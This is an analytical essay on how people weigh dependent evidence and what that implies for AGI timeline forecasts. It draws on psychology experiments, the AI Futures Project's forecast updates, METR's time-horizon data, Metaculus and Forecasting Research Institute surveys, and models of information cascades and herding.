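The participants' answers didn't depend on which sample the second technician had used. The data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about ten to one. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that lay people are insensitive to shared evidence, and on this task they were. But ignoring the distinction would cause only a small error here, since a second look at the same sample should add 11 points and a look at a new one 15. The gap is only four points because much of the uncertainty is about the technicians.

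The participants also moved too little in response to all the reports, so they did not become overconfident even though they failed to discount the shared sample. Someone who overlooks that evidence is shared will give it too much weight relative to separate evidence, but she may still move too little overall if she is cautious about everything she hears.

The shared sample mattered more when the technicians disagreed. Suppose the first two reports are positive and the third is negative. If the second and third reports came from the same sample, they cancel out exactly and leave the chance of disease at 74%. If the first two came from the same sample and the third from another, the chance is 67%. Participants missed this difference as well.

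Before the second report, Pilditch and colleagues asked people which sample they wanted the next technician to examine. About half chose a new sample, 36% chose the same one, and 13% thought it made no difference. The new sample was the better choice, but re-examining the same one would have been nearly as informative, so preferring that wasn't absurd.

### Noticing without discounting

People often notice when one source has influenced another. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case in which two investigators reached the same conclusion. In one of the cases, the second investigator had read the first one's report. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 when the second investigator had read the first report and 11 when he hadn't. But they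 put the final probability of a tumour or guilt at 84% in the dependent case and 87% in the independent one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

One investigator was a senior who was right 95% of the time, and the other was a novice who was right 80% of the time. Participants were told to assume a starting probability of 10%. Two independent reports should raise it to 89%. If the novice had blindly copied the senior, the reports should raise it to only 68%. Participants who saw more dependence between the reports did change their minds less after the second one, but the link was weak, explaining only about 4% of the variation.

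In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch found the same gap with more than 400 people and all three kinds of link between sources. Participants were investigating a warehouse fire and could hear from a second expert who had read the first expert's report or from one who hadn't. Most preferred the one who hadn't, though their preference was weaker when both available experts worked for different companies from the first and had looked at different evidence. Yet once participants had heard the reports, which second expert they had heard from made no clear difference to their beliefs. The design may partly explain this, since everyone read both reports and then had to imagine having read only one.

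Other experiments have found that people do discount repeated evidence, especially when the repetition is obvious. Xie and Hayes (2022) describe earlier work in which hearing more retellings of a colleague's one mistake didn't lower people's opinion of him any further. The results are less clear when a report mixes old and new information. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020) report in *Social influence and informational independence* that two then-recent studies of whether people discount opinions that aren't independent had reached opposite answers. AGI forecasts usually mix old and new information, so a reader who would probably recognise a repeated METR figure on its own may not notice it in ten essays that each add a new argument.

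### Undervaluing dependent reports

Listeners should not always give less weight to a dependent source. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, asked 200 people about a plane crash that was equally likely to be sabotage or an accident. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, were each wrong 20% of the time when they worked alone. In one scenario, Bailey had seen Campbell's report before writing her own.

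The effect depends on how Campbell's report changes Bailey's accuracy. In the paper's example, Bailey's error rate falls to 10% if Campbell is right and rises to 40% if Campbell is wrong. The probability of sabotage should then be as follows.

| Reports so far | Bailey worked alone | Bailey saw Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey: sabotage, Campbell: accident | 50% | 60% |

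In the first row, reading the report lowers Bailey's overall error rate from 20% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, because Campbell is usually right. In the last row, Bailey read that the crash was an accident and still concluded that it was sabotage. If it was sabotage, Campbell was wrong and Bailey resisted the mistake (0.2 × 0.6 = 12%). If it was an accident, Campbell was right and Bailey made a mistake anyway (0.8 × 0.1 = 8%). The odds are therefore 12 to 8 in favour of sabotage. It is better for Bailey to have worked alone only when the two agree.

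Participants handled agreement reasonably well and gave more weight to independent experts. Unlike the people who judged the cell samples, they compared both scenarios side by side, which may have helped. But they didn't recognise when dependence was useful. Pilditch and colleagues asked each participant how seeing Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, and used the answers to work out what that participant should have concluded. Only 34% chose the scenario their own answers favoured when only Bailey had reported, about the rate expected from guessing among the three options, and 36% did when the experts disagreed.

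Many of these errors may have been small. The median participant thought Bailey would be wrong 15% of the time after seeing a correct report and 36% of the time after seeing an incorrect one. With those numbers, dependence raises the probability from 80% to just under 81% in the first row and from 50% to just under 52% in the last row, so someone who judged the two scenarios equally good would have been almost right.

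Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, later proved mathematically that dependence can be an advantage when information is incomplete or contradictory. They again found that lay people accepted the assumptions behind the result but not its consequences. In simpler laboratory experiments that paid participants for accuracy, Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals and too little to weakly correlated ones.

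For AGI forecasts, this matters most when someone disagrees. Zvi Mowshowitz had read the AI Futures Project's case for 2027 when he put the chance at under 50%. If reading other people's arguments usually makes him more accurate, his doubts deserve more weight because he had read the case. A listener who dismissed him for not being independent would make the same mistake as the participants.

### How far this carries over to AGI

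AGI forecasters have more room to disagree than the teams in the many-analysts projects, because those teams estimated something from the data they were given, whereas METR's chart doesn't give a date for AGI. If separate specialists can't agree on red cards, we should expect separate readers of METR's chart to give a wide range of dates. When a group of them names nearly the same year, the clarity of the chart is only one possible explanation. The analysts in these projects came from many institutions, while the six authors who all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 had published their forecasts together.

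The projects also can't show how often a majority of such forecasters will be right. Nobody knows the true effect of skin tone on red cards, so Silberzahn and colleagues could measure how much their teams' estimates differed but not how accurate they were. Enke and Zimmermann knew the correct answers in the Bonn experiment only because they had written the program that generated the numbers.

The experiments on listeners probably carry over better, at least as a warning. Their participants were mostly students and online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar problem, whereas people who follow AGI closely have months to think and can ask a forecaster what she relied on. But the participants knew exactly how their sources were connected and how reliable each one was, and many still failed to use this information. Readers of AGI forecasts rarely know either of these things. Practice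 may not help them. When Enke and Zimmermann had people trade on the same kind of information and told them the right answer after every round, the traders learned little, if anything.

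## Do AGI forecasters weigh the shared evidence differently?

Nobody has given AGI forecasters a single data set and had them analyze it separately, as Silberzahn and colleagues did with the red cards. The AI Futures Project comes closest. Its forecasters share their data and a computer model, the AI Futures Model, but each enters his own estimates of the quantities that nobody can measure, then adjusts the model's result for whatever he thinks it leaves out. The forecasters are colleagues who discuss their work, so their estimates probably differ less than strangers' would.

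### Same model, dates two years apart

In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Each had brought his date forward by about two years since the start of the year, but they were still about two years apart.

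Most of the shift that Kokotajlo and Lifland shared came from data. They switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. On an exponential trend, the wait for any given horizon is proportional to the doubling time, so the new estimates cut Kokotajlo's wait by 27% and Lifland's by 18%. Counting from April, Kokotajlo's wait fell by a bit more than a third overall and Lifland's by a bit more than a quarter, so the shorter doubling time probably explains more than half of each change.

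Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which saves a little over six months at his new rate of one doubling every four months. Lifland could look at the same model, but the update mentions no such change from him. METR's measurements can't show which of them was right. In METR's note on the chart's limits, one of its main authors wonders whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a human.

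Forecasters also have to decide what shape the trend will take. An AI that could do everything would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon may eventually grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months,

or nT months if d is exactly 1. Going from one hour to 2,048 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. If the first takes four months, the whole journey takes 44 months when d is 1, 27 months when d is 0.9 and 74 months when d is 1.1. According to METR's note, there is little data on how far growth will depart from an exponential, and the AI Futures Model's setting for it can move the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

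Lifland and colleagues added two other methods in August, citing strong disagreement about this setting as one reason. The three authors' forecasts still differed greatly.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

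Lifland and Kokotajlo nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, but differ by forty years on how late it could arrive. Lifland gives a 50% chance that it arrives after January 2030, while Kokotajlo gives just over 10%.

The forecasters differ partly in how far they trust the model. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved its forecast only one month earlier and was slightly more confident. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with its predecessor, forecasting 2030 for a similar milestone when that model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead also thought the model was overconfident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

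Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods gave him nearly the same date "independently". The methods were based on task length, the speed-up of software engineers and company revenue, and he had guessed their inputs without working out what date they would produce. This is some evidence that his date doesn't depend on one method, but he made all the guesses. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

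Kokotajlo also checked his date against *AI 2027*, a scenario he and his colleagues had published in 2025. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. But the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The check therefore uses new evidence about pace to adjust an old forecast of Kokotajlo's.

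The method based on engineers' speed-up shows how much judgment goes into one input. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks AI currently makes engineers 2 times as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, so this quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. He chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to other researchers, so the growth would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

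Kokotajlo's estimate of a 2-times speed-up is a compromise between sources that disagree. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which Kokotajlo suspects is too high. Another researcher's private estimate for AI research as a whole was 1.7. With everything else unchanged, Kokotajlo's calculation would have given the spring of 2029 if he had used 1.2, and the autumn of 2027 if he had used 4.

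One person's reading of the evidence can change without new evidence. A commenter on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided that he was "pretty close to Eli", and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If a forecaster might have given a different date on another day, then some of the disagreement and some of the agreement between two forecasters is noise.

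### How much latitude does METR's chart leave?

In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Two forecasters who agreed about everything else could still be a year and a half apart if one started from the lowest value and the other from the highest. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem, but they would still have to decide which value to use for GPT-5.6 Sol.

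The kind of task makes an even larger difference. METR's note reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same rate, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. A forecaster who expects AGI to need this skill can therefore give a date about two years later than one who doesn't, even if both accept every number on METR's chart. Some of METR's other choices hardly matter. For example, using the arithmetic mean of the human completion times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%, which would shift a forecast by little more than a month.

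A more serious worry is that AI companies can train their models on any task a computer can grade. In its note, METR says that such tasks will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless METR makes them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to do.

Critics have also pointed out that the chart was based on few tasks when it became famous. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. One or two extra successes could therefore move a model's horizon considerably. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its measured 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because failing all six tasks lasting two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. METR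 had also published descriptions of its tasks, so a company could have trained for them, deliberately or not.

The post also suggested that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. This part of the criticism held up less well. A METR employee replied that other curves produce an exponential trend too. A reader who had estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve got wider error bars but a similar trend. Another reader removed METR's shortest tasks and found almost the same slope relating task length to the models' success, although the points were more scattered.

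The discussion under the post also showed how differently people can read the same results. One commenter noted that OpenAI's o3 had scored 66% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 70%, and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about three times as long as o3's, but its raw score was only nine points higher. He thought a chart of the scores would have suited people who believe AI progress is slowing. Both measures are accurate, and forecasters have to judge which is better evidence about AGI.

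Naam bases his case against the chart on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He says the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts rely heavily on what METR found at Anthropic. So the two sides disagree partly about which company's evidence to trust, and each could learn from the other's evidence.

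### One report, updates of different sizes

METR's assessment of Anthropic affected Kokotajlo and Lifland much more than anything earlier in the year. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been around 2030, a year or more after Kokotajlo's, but both men then moved to 2027. This almost closed the gap between their forecasts for that milestone, whereas the April and August data had hardly changed the gap for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone.

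Readers of the report didn't have to reach that conclusion. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

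METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues took the report to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Progress was running at 1.9 times its old rate, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 if progress was running at 1.4 times its old rate, and 1.08 if it was running at 1.1 times.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. When a measurement contradicts a model like this, a forecaster can doubt either one. Suppose he starts at 4%, and thinks METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up were real. If METR would also report it 10% of the time when the speed-up wasn't real, he should now give the speed-up a 25% chance. If METR would make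 that mistake only 1% of the time, he should give it 77%. Forecasters who agree about every number in the report can therefore draw very different conclusions, depending on how much they trust METR.

People outside Anthropic and METR also have little opportunity to check METR's reading of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so they mainly have to rely on METR's reading and will share any mistake in it.

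In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) explains that he made only minor updates because he had already made major ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for some time that their progress was speeding up, and he had believed them. The size of a forecaster's update therefore doesn't show how much weight he gives a report, since he may already have believed its conclusion. In his later post, Mowshowitz complains that many of his colleagues were only now correcting an earlier failure to update. But he put his own chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "not so far under 50%", so he and the AI Futures Project differ less than their headlines suggest.

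### Different dates for different events

The median AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, moved later between November 2025 and July 2026, in the opposite direction to the AI Futures Project's. By late July, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters).

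Metaculus forecasters may have been impressed by METR's chart even though their median moved later, because a median can move later just because time has passed without AGI arriving. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already. Her median stays the same distance away, so over eight months it moves eight months later without any change of view. She has to see some evidence of faster progress for her median to stay on the same date, and a lot for it to move two years earlier, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did. The Metaculus median can also move because the people who forecast there change from month to month.

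In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters and runs tournaments for them, published much later dates. The median was 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
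| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | – |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | AGI before 2100 |
| Experts, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | AGI before 2100 |

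The last column affects how the medians can be compared. The institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the medians apply only if it does. An expert who held both of these typical views would think AGI had a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving before 2050, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out a different possibility, that governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. Lifland and two colleagues, who shared one model, admitted in August that they hadn't been clear about this. Their documentation implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none.

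Definitions explain much of the gap between the AI Futures Project and Metaculus. An Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers, whereas Metaculus's "first general AI system" must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware. METR's chart is little help in forecasting that ability. According to the METR note, one 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A forecaster could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and Metaculus's general system in 2032 and agree with both forecasts.

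The difference between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel is harder to explain. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This milestone is roughly as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, and probably more so. The panel's typical expert gave about the same probability to AGI before 2050. If definitions caused the difference, the group with the harder milestone should have the later date, but it has the earlier one. The panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic, and allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Neither the timing nor the slowdowns seem likely to account for two decades, so much of the difference must lie in how the two groups weigh the evidence for rapid progress.

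### When opposing forecasters compared their evidence

If forecasters disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, both times mainly on how dangerous AI is rather than when AGI will arrive.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later with the other. The institute rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. The two groups barely converged over months of argument, and the AI experts ended with a median forecast of a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38%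 for the superforecasters.

The tournament covered many subjects, so its participants may not have spent long enough on AI. In 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They spent eight weeks reading the same material, debating it and looking for questions that could settle their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

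The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The institute expected one of the best they found to narrow the roughly twenty-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point. Both sides therefore expected to keep disagreeing even after years of new evidence. They were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute seems to have been about how quickly the world could change, which is also what divides AGI forecasters.

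Both projects are now old. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the collaboration finished well before METR published its chart. The institute also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Still, the two groups read the same material and heard each other's best arguments, and their forecasts stayed more than a factor of a hundred apart, so sharing and discussing evidence doesn't guarantee agreement.

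### How much agreement is there to count?

People who count different readings of the same evidence as confirmation can cite Kokotajlo and Lifland. For most of 2026, the two had the same data and the same model, but their forecasts were about two years apart, so nobody could have worked out one date from the other. When METR's report moved both forecasts to 2027, it showed that two people who had been weighing the evidence differently both found the report very strong. Their agreement would have been less informative if they had always agreed. The second opinion should still count for less than a separate one, because they analysed the report together.

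However, the August forecasts also suggest that combining their readings achieves little. The medians of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had a standard deviation of about 13 months, but each man was much less certain of his own date than that. Kokotajlo spread 80% of his probability over three years, and Lifland spread his over 43. If the main danger were that each would misread the evidence in his own way, their medians should have been more scattered. Their wide ranges suggest that they mostly worry about things that would make all three wrong together, such as the trend breaking down, and averaging their dates would not reduce that risk.

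AGI forecasters also generally agree less than the closeness of their dates suggests. Kokotajlo's November 2027 and Metaculus's August 2028 are only nine months apart, but they are for different events, and only Kokotajlo's assumes that nobody slows AI down. Two forecasts should count as agreeing only if they concern the same event, make the same assumptions, and were both made before or both made after METR's November report. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 meet these conditions. Mowshowitz answered nearly the same question about the same report and didn't quite agree with them.

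## How much of the agreement comes from deference or selection?

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish many of the numbers behind their forecasts, so readers can see roughly how each man reaches his dates. Most people with a date in mind for AGI have no such numbers. Some took their date, wholly or partly, from somebody like Kokotajlo, which is deference. Others became interested in AGI because a chart or an argument had convinced them, which is selection, and they would have agreed even if they had never read one another. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement comes from either, but there is some evidence on both.

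### The same ten people

By 2022 it had become fashionable in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for people to ask one another when AGI would arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few of those who answered had formed an independent impression. People might be treating one another's dates as separate evidence when all the dates came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke feared that hearing dates repeated would make people too sure of them, and that friends who talked mostly to each other would converge for no good reason.

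One commenter under the post described something similar from 2018. More than a dozen people had said AI was about to pass some threshold, and when the commenter asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He turned out to be right about a year later, but a listener who counted a dozen opinions may have heard only one, and if Hassabis had been wrong, everyone who repeated him would have been wrong too.

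Clarke's post linked to a survey that Kokotajlo had suggested. In October 2022, 91 forum users answered it, naming whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, and the respondents themselves. Next came Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, followed by many people with fewer mentions. Clarke also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors as one group, because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

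The results only partly fit Clarke's worry. A few names dominated, but many people said they relied on their own judgment, though some may have overstated how much. One reader of the results thought that they themselves might have claimed an independent view on the form when they really had confusion, some intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to this reader, who would have given those dates less weight if seeing them for the first time.

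The survey also couldn't show how strongly anyone deferred. Someone who copied Cotra's median would have given the same answer as someone who moved a year towards it. The survey didn't collect reasons or trace whom the less popular names were following. Anyone who saw the post could respond, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who forecasts AGI.

This evidence is dated, because the survey was done when Bio Anchors was the best-known model, before ChatGPT and more than two years before METR's chart. There seems to be no newer survey of the same kind, only remarks by individual forecasters, such as Kokotajlo's about deferring to other researchers on one of his doubling times. Another forecaster, commenting on *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says his published probabilities are closer to the view he would hold without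 deferring, because he wants to avoid "deference cascades". Deferring would give him a somewhat later median and a wider range. But he finds the two views hard to separate, since he formed his own by talking to many other people.

### How a cascade starts

Deferring to others can be sensible for each person and still leave a group much less informed than it looks. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade.

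Suppose forecasters start with even odds on AGI before 2035. Each has private evidence, perhaps from using AI in her job, that points the right way two times out of three. They publish in turn, and each says only whether she thinks AGI before 2035 is more likely than not. If her odds are exactly even, she goes by her own evidence.

| Forecaster | Odds from earlier answers | If her evidence favours yes | If her evidence favours no |
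|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1:1 | 2:1, answers yes | 1:2, answers no |
| Second, after one yes | 2:1 | 4:1, answers yes | 1:1, answers no |
| Third, after two yeses | 4:1 | 8:1, answers yes | 2:1, answers yes |
| Fourth, after three yeses | 4:1 | 8:1, answers yes | 2:1, answers yes |

The first two answers depend on the forecasters' own evidence, so two yeses move everyone else to 4:1, or 80%. The third forecaster will then say yes whatever her own evidence is, and reasonably so, because unfavourable evidence would only lower her odds to 2:1. The fourth forecaster therefore can't learn anything from her answer and also starts at 4:1, as does every later forecaster. Everyone from the third onward fails Goldman's test, since they would have agreed just as readily if the first two had been wrong.

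The cascade is wrong one time in five. The first two forecasters are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start again, so right cascades are four times as common as wrong ones. If 101 forecasters had each published what their own evidence favoured, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Confidence stopped at 80% in the jury model because the shared evidence was no better than that, whereas here the forecasters have plenty of good evidence between them but don't share most of it.

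Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If the hundredth forecaster has evidence strong enough to outweigh 4:1 and says no, everyone after her has a reason to reconsider, even though 99 people have said yes.

A strict cascade happens only when forecasters give answers as crude as these. If the third forecaster had given a probability, it would have been 67% or 89% depending on her evidence, so a reader could have worked out which way her evidence pointed. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland each publish three dates, which give readers clues of this kind that a bare "around 2030" would not.

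In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) gave each participant a private draw from one of two urns and paid those who correctly guessed which urn it came from. Participants announced their guesses in turn. When the earlier guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw, participants usually did so and followed those guesses, forming a cascade.

The theory did less well in a follow-up, *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, in which Huck and Oechssler (1999) found little sign that participants were applying Bayes' rule. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. If AGI forecasters stick to their own signals in the same way, their forecasts will reveal more of their private evidence. But a participant who has drawn a ball knows that she has evidence of her own, whereas someone new to AI forecasting may think that hers is worthless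 compared with Kokotajlo's.

### Can a visible median have this effect?

Forecasting platforms usually show each user what the others think. Metaculus, for example, shows a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Even a user who moves only partway toward that median can make the crowd's forecast less informative.

Suppose that each forecaster publishes a date halfway between her independent estimate and the average of the dates already published. The first estimates 2030 and publishes it. The second and third both estimate 2040. The second publishes 2035, and the third, who sees an average of 2032.5, publishes 2036.25. The three published dates average 2033.75. If each forecaster had published her independent estimate, the average would have been about 2036.7. The first forecaster's estimate has 62.5% of the weight in the final average instead of a third. With ten forecasters under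 the same rule, it would still have 35% instead of 10%.

Each later forecaster may well have improved her own date by looking at the earlier forecasts, because she added other people's information to hers. But the average gets worse, because it would have included that information anyway and now gives less weight to her own impression.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a public website for forecasting company earnings. Its records let them see which users had viewed other people's forecasts before making their own. Those who had looked put less weight on their private information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate.

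People who looked at the page might have had little private information, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site. They hid the page from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast, then restored the page and let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten of them. It was less accurate for two and tied for one. In November 2015 Estimize stopped showing users the consensus before they forecast, and over the following year its consensus became more accurate.

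The consensus also moved towards whatever the most influential users had predicted, and those users were no more accurate than anyone else. That result ought to worry readers of AGI forecasts, since a few well-known people receive so much of the attention. But Estimize's users may include a company's own employees and customers, who know things that other forecasters don't. AGI forecasters rely more on public charts, so they have less private information to lose by deferring to others, though they can still lose their separate readings of the charts.

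*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a long-running debate about whether seeing other people's answers harms a crowd's judgment. Some researchers expect herding, while others think that the answers help people avoid wild guesses. Seeing the answers could easily have both effects.

Metaculus offers thin but mildly reassuring evidence about herding. A volunteer analyst looked at 626 yes-or-no questions due to resolve within a year. If later users had mostly herded around the median, forecasts should have bunched together as more people joined, but they didn't. On a subset of the questions, the middle half of forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points with eight forecasters and about the same with 32. But this check can't detect herding that is equally strong from the start, and it left out all long-range questions, the kind people ask about AGI. Metaculus also hides the median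 for a while on some questions, which limits copying, though people who join after that can see it.

### Who becomes an AGI forecaster?

Two people can agree without copying each other if the same thing drew them to the subject. Suppose that 1,000 people look at METR's chart and 200 conclude from it that AGI may be close. Those 200 have much more reason to write about AGI than the others do. If 30% of them become forecasters but only 1% of the others do, there will be 60 forecasters who found the chart convincing and 8 who didn't. So 88% of the forecasters found it convincing, compared with 20% of everyone who looked at it.

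A listener who knows about this selection can allow for it, but the agreement is then very weak evidence. Suppose a good chart would convince half of its readers and a bad one only a fifth. If ten randomly chosen readers all trust the chart, each multiplies the odds that it is good by 2.5, and together they multiply the odds by about 9,500. Among forecasters, however, 97% would trust a good chart and 88% would trust a bad one. Ten forecasters who all trust it multiply the odds by only about 2.6, about as much as one randomly chosen reader would. This is true even if no forecaster copied another and each studied the chart carefully.

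The real rates are unknown, but there are signs of this kind of selection. Metaculus' *FAQ* lists effective altruism and artificial intelligence among its main subjects and describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes. Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's two founders, also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on making technologies such as AI safer and more beneficial. A site like that probably attracts people who already take AGI seriously. The *FAQ*'s account of the wisdom of crowds requires that the whole group not be "biased in the same way".

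Two surveys from 2026 show how much AGI forecasts can depend on who is asked. In February, 59 participants in a survey of AI safety leaders let the organisers publish their answers. Their median for AGI was 2033, and 73% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which also includes strong general forecasters. The experts' median was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

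The first survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That isn't obviously easier than the institute's requirement, which is to beat a professional in the top tenth, so the definitions may not explain the 17-year gap. An obvious explanation is selection, since people who think AGI is fifty years away rarely make a career of AI safety.

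That doesn't show which group is right. The safety leaders may expect AGI soon because they understand the evidence better, and people who understood it would also have been more likely to enter the field. Selection for good judgment or for a particular belief could produce the same survey result.

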